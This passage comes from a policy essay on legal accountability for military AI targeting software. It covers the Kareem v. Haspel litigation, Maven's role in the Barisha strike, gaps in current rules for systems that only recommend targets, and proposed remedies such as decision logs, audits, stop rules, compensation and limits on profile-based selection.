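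Kareem appealed and lost on different grounds. In January 2021, a three-judge panel ruled in *Kareem v. Haspel* (Henderson, 2021) that he had never had standing, because he had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out any of the five attacks or that any of them was aimed at him. Syria, Russia and others were bombing the same areas, and the Syrian government had a record of killing journalists. Kareem had said that one missile was an American-made Hellfire, but his lawyer conceded that he could not know this for certain. The panel threw out Collyer's decision on state secrets without saying whether it was right.

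Henderson's criticism of Kareem's evidence was reasonable, since Syrian or Russian forces may well have carried out all five attacks. But her standard is very hard to meet, because a person has to find out who fired at him in a war zone before a court will ask the government anything. She warned that otherwise anyone who used an electronic device, had some contact with militants and was near several explosions could bring such a case. That description also fits the people whom a score based on phone records puts at risk.

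The courts never decided whether either man was on a kill list. After almost four years of litigation, the government had not had to explain or justify anything, and the judges had not discussed whether SKYNET was good at finding couriers. The case ended long before anyone had to explain the machine, so its complexity never became an obstacle.

### The vehicle at Barisha

There was much less doubt about who had fired in an attack in Syria in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. A farm labourer named Barakat was about 300 metres away in a vehicle with two friends, who were driving him home from work at an olive press. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

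According to Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, which Shabibi relies on, the project's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After the broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven's vehicle detection was supervised and involved no judgement about anyone's pattern of life. Detecting a vehicle doesn't establish that it is hostile, and the published account doesn't establish what the software displayed or how the commander interpreted it. The software may have correctly detected a vehicle, in which case the fatal mistake would have been a person's conclusion about who was in it.

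An investigator would want to know what the alert consisted of, what the commander believed about the vehicle, and whether anyone took a second look. The investigator could learn most of this from a recording of the screen and an interview with the commander, without an explanation of how a neural network recognises a truck. But Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, so for more than six years Barakat and his supporters did not know to ask about it. The institutional view explains this case better than Matthias does, because there were people who could have answered and the military chose not to publish what they said.

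### Rules for weapons, and for software that recommends

Most of the new rules governments have written or discussed since 2012 concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. These rules leave out most software of the kind used in Gaza and Iran, because a person approves its recommendations.

| Rule or process | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
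|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Binding law | Yes. It applies to the people who use the software |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | No, if the use is exclusively for the military, defence or national security |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | No. It covers weapon systems |
| Pentagon principles for AI | Pentagon policy | Yes, in very general terms |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No binding rules agreed | No, under the draft definition |
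| UN General Assembly talks on military AI | Discussion | Yes, but they have produced no binding rules |

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains some of the world's strictest duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, but it can apply when a police force uses the same product. An airline passenger whom software flags as suspicious therefore has more legal protection than a person whom an army's software recommends for attack. The EU court's ruling on passenger data adds to the passenger's protection.

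In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) cites the current version, from January 2023. A program that produces a list is not a weapon system, so the directive's reviews don't apply to it. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, are broader. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes the "Responsible" principle, under which personnel must exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. This principle applies to everyone in Amina's case from the model builder onwards, but it does not specify who must answer for what. The paper also warns that such principles are hard to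 translate into concrete actions.

Congress has considered closing this gap. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development and recommendations to attack, Brian Hudson reported on 1 July in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). By then, Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Reuters reporting he cites.

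The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Sari explains that the ability to select a target distinguishes such a weapon from a decision support tool.

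Under the draft, a system that picks its own targets within a class that people have set still counts as autonomous, according to a UN transcript of the expert group's talks. A drone that received a list of phones from a clustering program and attacked them by itself would be an autonomous weapon, and the program might count as part of it. If the army added an officer who approved each target after two seconds, the same drone and list would probably fall outside the definition. Sari recognises the general worry that a state could use a nominal human contribution to avoid the rules.

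States would also need to agree on how much control is enough. Campaigners began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013, but Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find that the term still has no universally accepted definition. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes a paragraph in the expert group's draft under which people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Almost every government would agree with that paragraph, including those whose investigations never reach a conclusion, so agreement alone would not ensure that anyone answers for an attack on the wrong person.

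The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but that Russia, the United States and others blocked it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter that favours a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

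The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A binding treaty with this definition would still have done little for Amina, because it would not have covered the software that put her on the list.

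The General Assembly opened a separate discussion with a resolution in December 2024. It concerns military AI as a whole, so it covers targeting recommendations. At a Security Council debate on new technology in war on 24 November 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. Her wording is broad enough to cover targeting software, but her appeal does not create a rule.

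### Which link each remedy repairs

Existing law covers the people who use targeting software, so many of the proposed remedies are meant to make that law usable. Each one addresses a different step in the events that led to Amina's death.

| Remedy | Whose part it addresses | Effect in Amina's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Data collector, reviewer | Connects the tower fault to her file and records the two-minute check |
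| Written definition of every target class | Model builder | Makes someone sign the claim about group four |
| Independent audit | Threshold setter | Tests the 300 added phones |
| Duty to investigate and publish | Commander, government | Gives her family an account |
| Compensation without proof of fault | The state | Pays her family |
| Ban on selecting people by learned profiles | Everyone who relies on the group | Stops group four from being a reason to list her |

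A written definition would take the least effort of these, and it deals with the problem that clustering adds. Before anyone used a group in targeting, an officer would have to write down what its members are supposed to do, why that makes them lawful targets and what would prove the claim wrong, and then sign it. For group four, the officer might write that members regularly carry orders between the armed group's units. A hospital rota would be good evidence that Amina does not. If the officer could not write such a sentence, the group would not be ready for use. An officer could easily evade the rule by writing something vague, such as "associated with the armed group", so a lawyer would have to be able to reject the definition.

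An audit would easily have caught the threshold setter's mistake. In a sample of 30 of the added phones, about 12 would have belonged to civilians, compared with three if the old error rate of 10% had still applied. With a true rate of 40%, the chance of finding three or fewer is less than one in 3,000. But an audit estimates the error rate for the whole list, so it could justify withdrawing all 300 names without revealing that Amina was a nurse.

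A log would help an investigator far more, if someone outside the army can read it. Kareem proposed borrowing the procedure for secret evidence in criminal trials, where a judge can let the government provide a summary instead of the secret itself. Collyer would not extend it to his lawsuit, and quoted an earlier ruling that any such remedy has to come from Congress. Congress could create one, for example by letting lawyers with security clearance see the log. The officials' best argument for secrecy is that a target who learns of the accusation can escape. That is a serious reason not to tell people they are on a list, but it no longer applies to Amina once she is dead. The need to protect informants and methods would still justify withholding parts of the log.

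Under Hudson's proposed "civilian stop rule", credible evidence of grave civilian harm would automatically require the army to suspend the system for similar missions, independent reviewers to examine the data and the approvals, and the government to explain the system's role in public. He takes the idea from software companies that stop releasing new versions when a service has failed too often. He also notes that the ICRC has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality.

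Commanders would object that a suspension in the middle of a war could get their own soldiers killed, and that staff working in a hurry without the software might kill more civilians. An enemy could also invent civilian deaths to get a useful system switched off. Limiting the suspension to similar missions would partly address these concerns. It is harder to settle who should judge whether the evidence is credible. If the US military made that decision, Barakat's claim would not have led to a suspension, because the military rejected it.

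If compensation didn't require proof of fault, families would have to show only that the army carried out the attack and that the victim was a civilian, not which of five people was careless. Having to pay could also influence the army's choices. Suppose the army paid $100,000 for each civilian death, the amount Faisal bin Ali Jaber's family was offered in Yemen, and each strike killed only its target. Attacking everyone on the list of 200 would cost $2 million for 20 civilians, and attacking everyone on the list of 500 would cost $14 million for 140. Using the longer list would kill 180 more fighters for an extra $12 million, or about $67,000 each. A finance officer would notice the increase, but it is small for a modern army, which might come to treat it as a fee. Compensation also wouldn't help someone like Kareem, who cannot prove which country attacked him, unless governments had to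 acknowledge their strikes.

A ban would be the strongest measure, but the bans under discussion would leave target lists legal if officers approve them. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. A ban on selecting people by learned profiles would have to apply to the list itself, whatever weapon the army then used.

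The case for such a ban is that it would remove the claim without an author and most of the errors that follow from it, but armies could then return to patterns that people write by hand, such as "military-age male". A narrower rule seems better. It would let an army use a learned profile to decide whom to investigate, but not as evidence when deciding whether to attack. Amina would still have lost her privacy, but the reviewer would have needed some other reason to approve her name, and the only other material in her file was the false visits to the depot. Analysts could get round the rule by starting from the score and then collecting just enough other material to fill the file. To catch them, an inspector would need a log of what they looked at and in what order.
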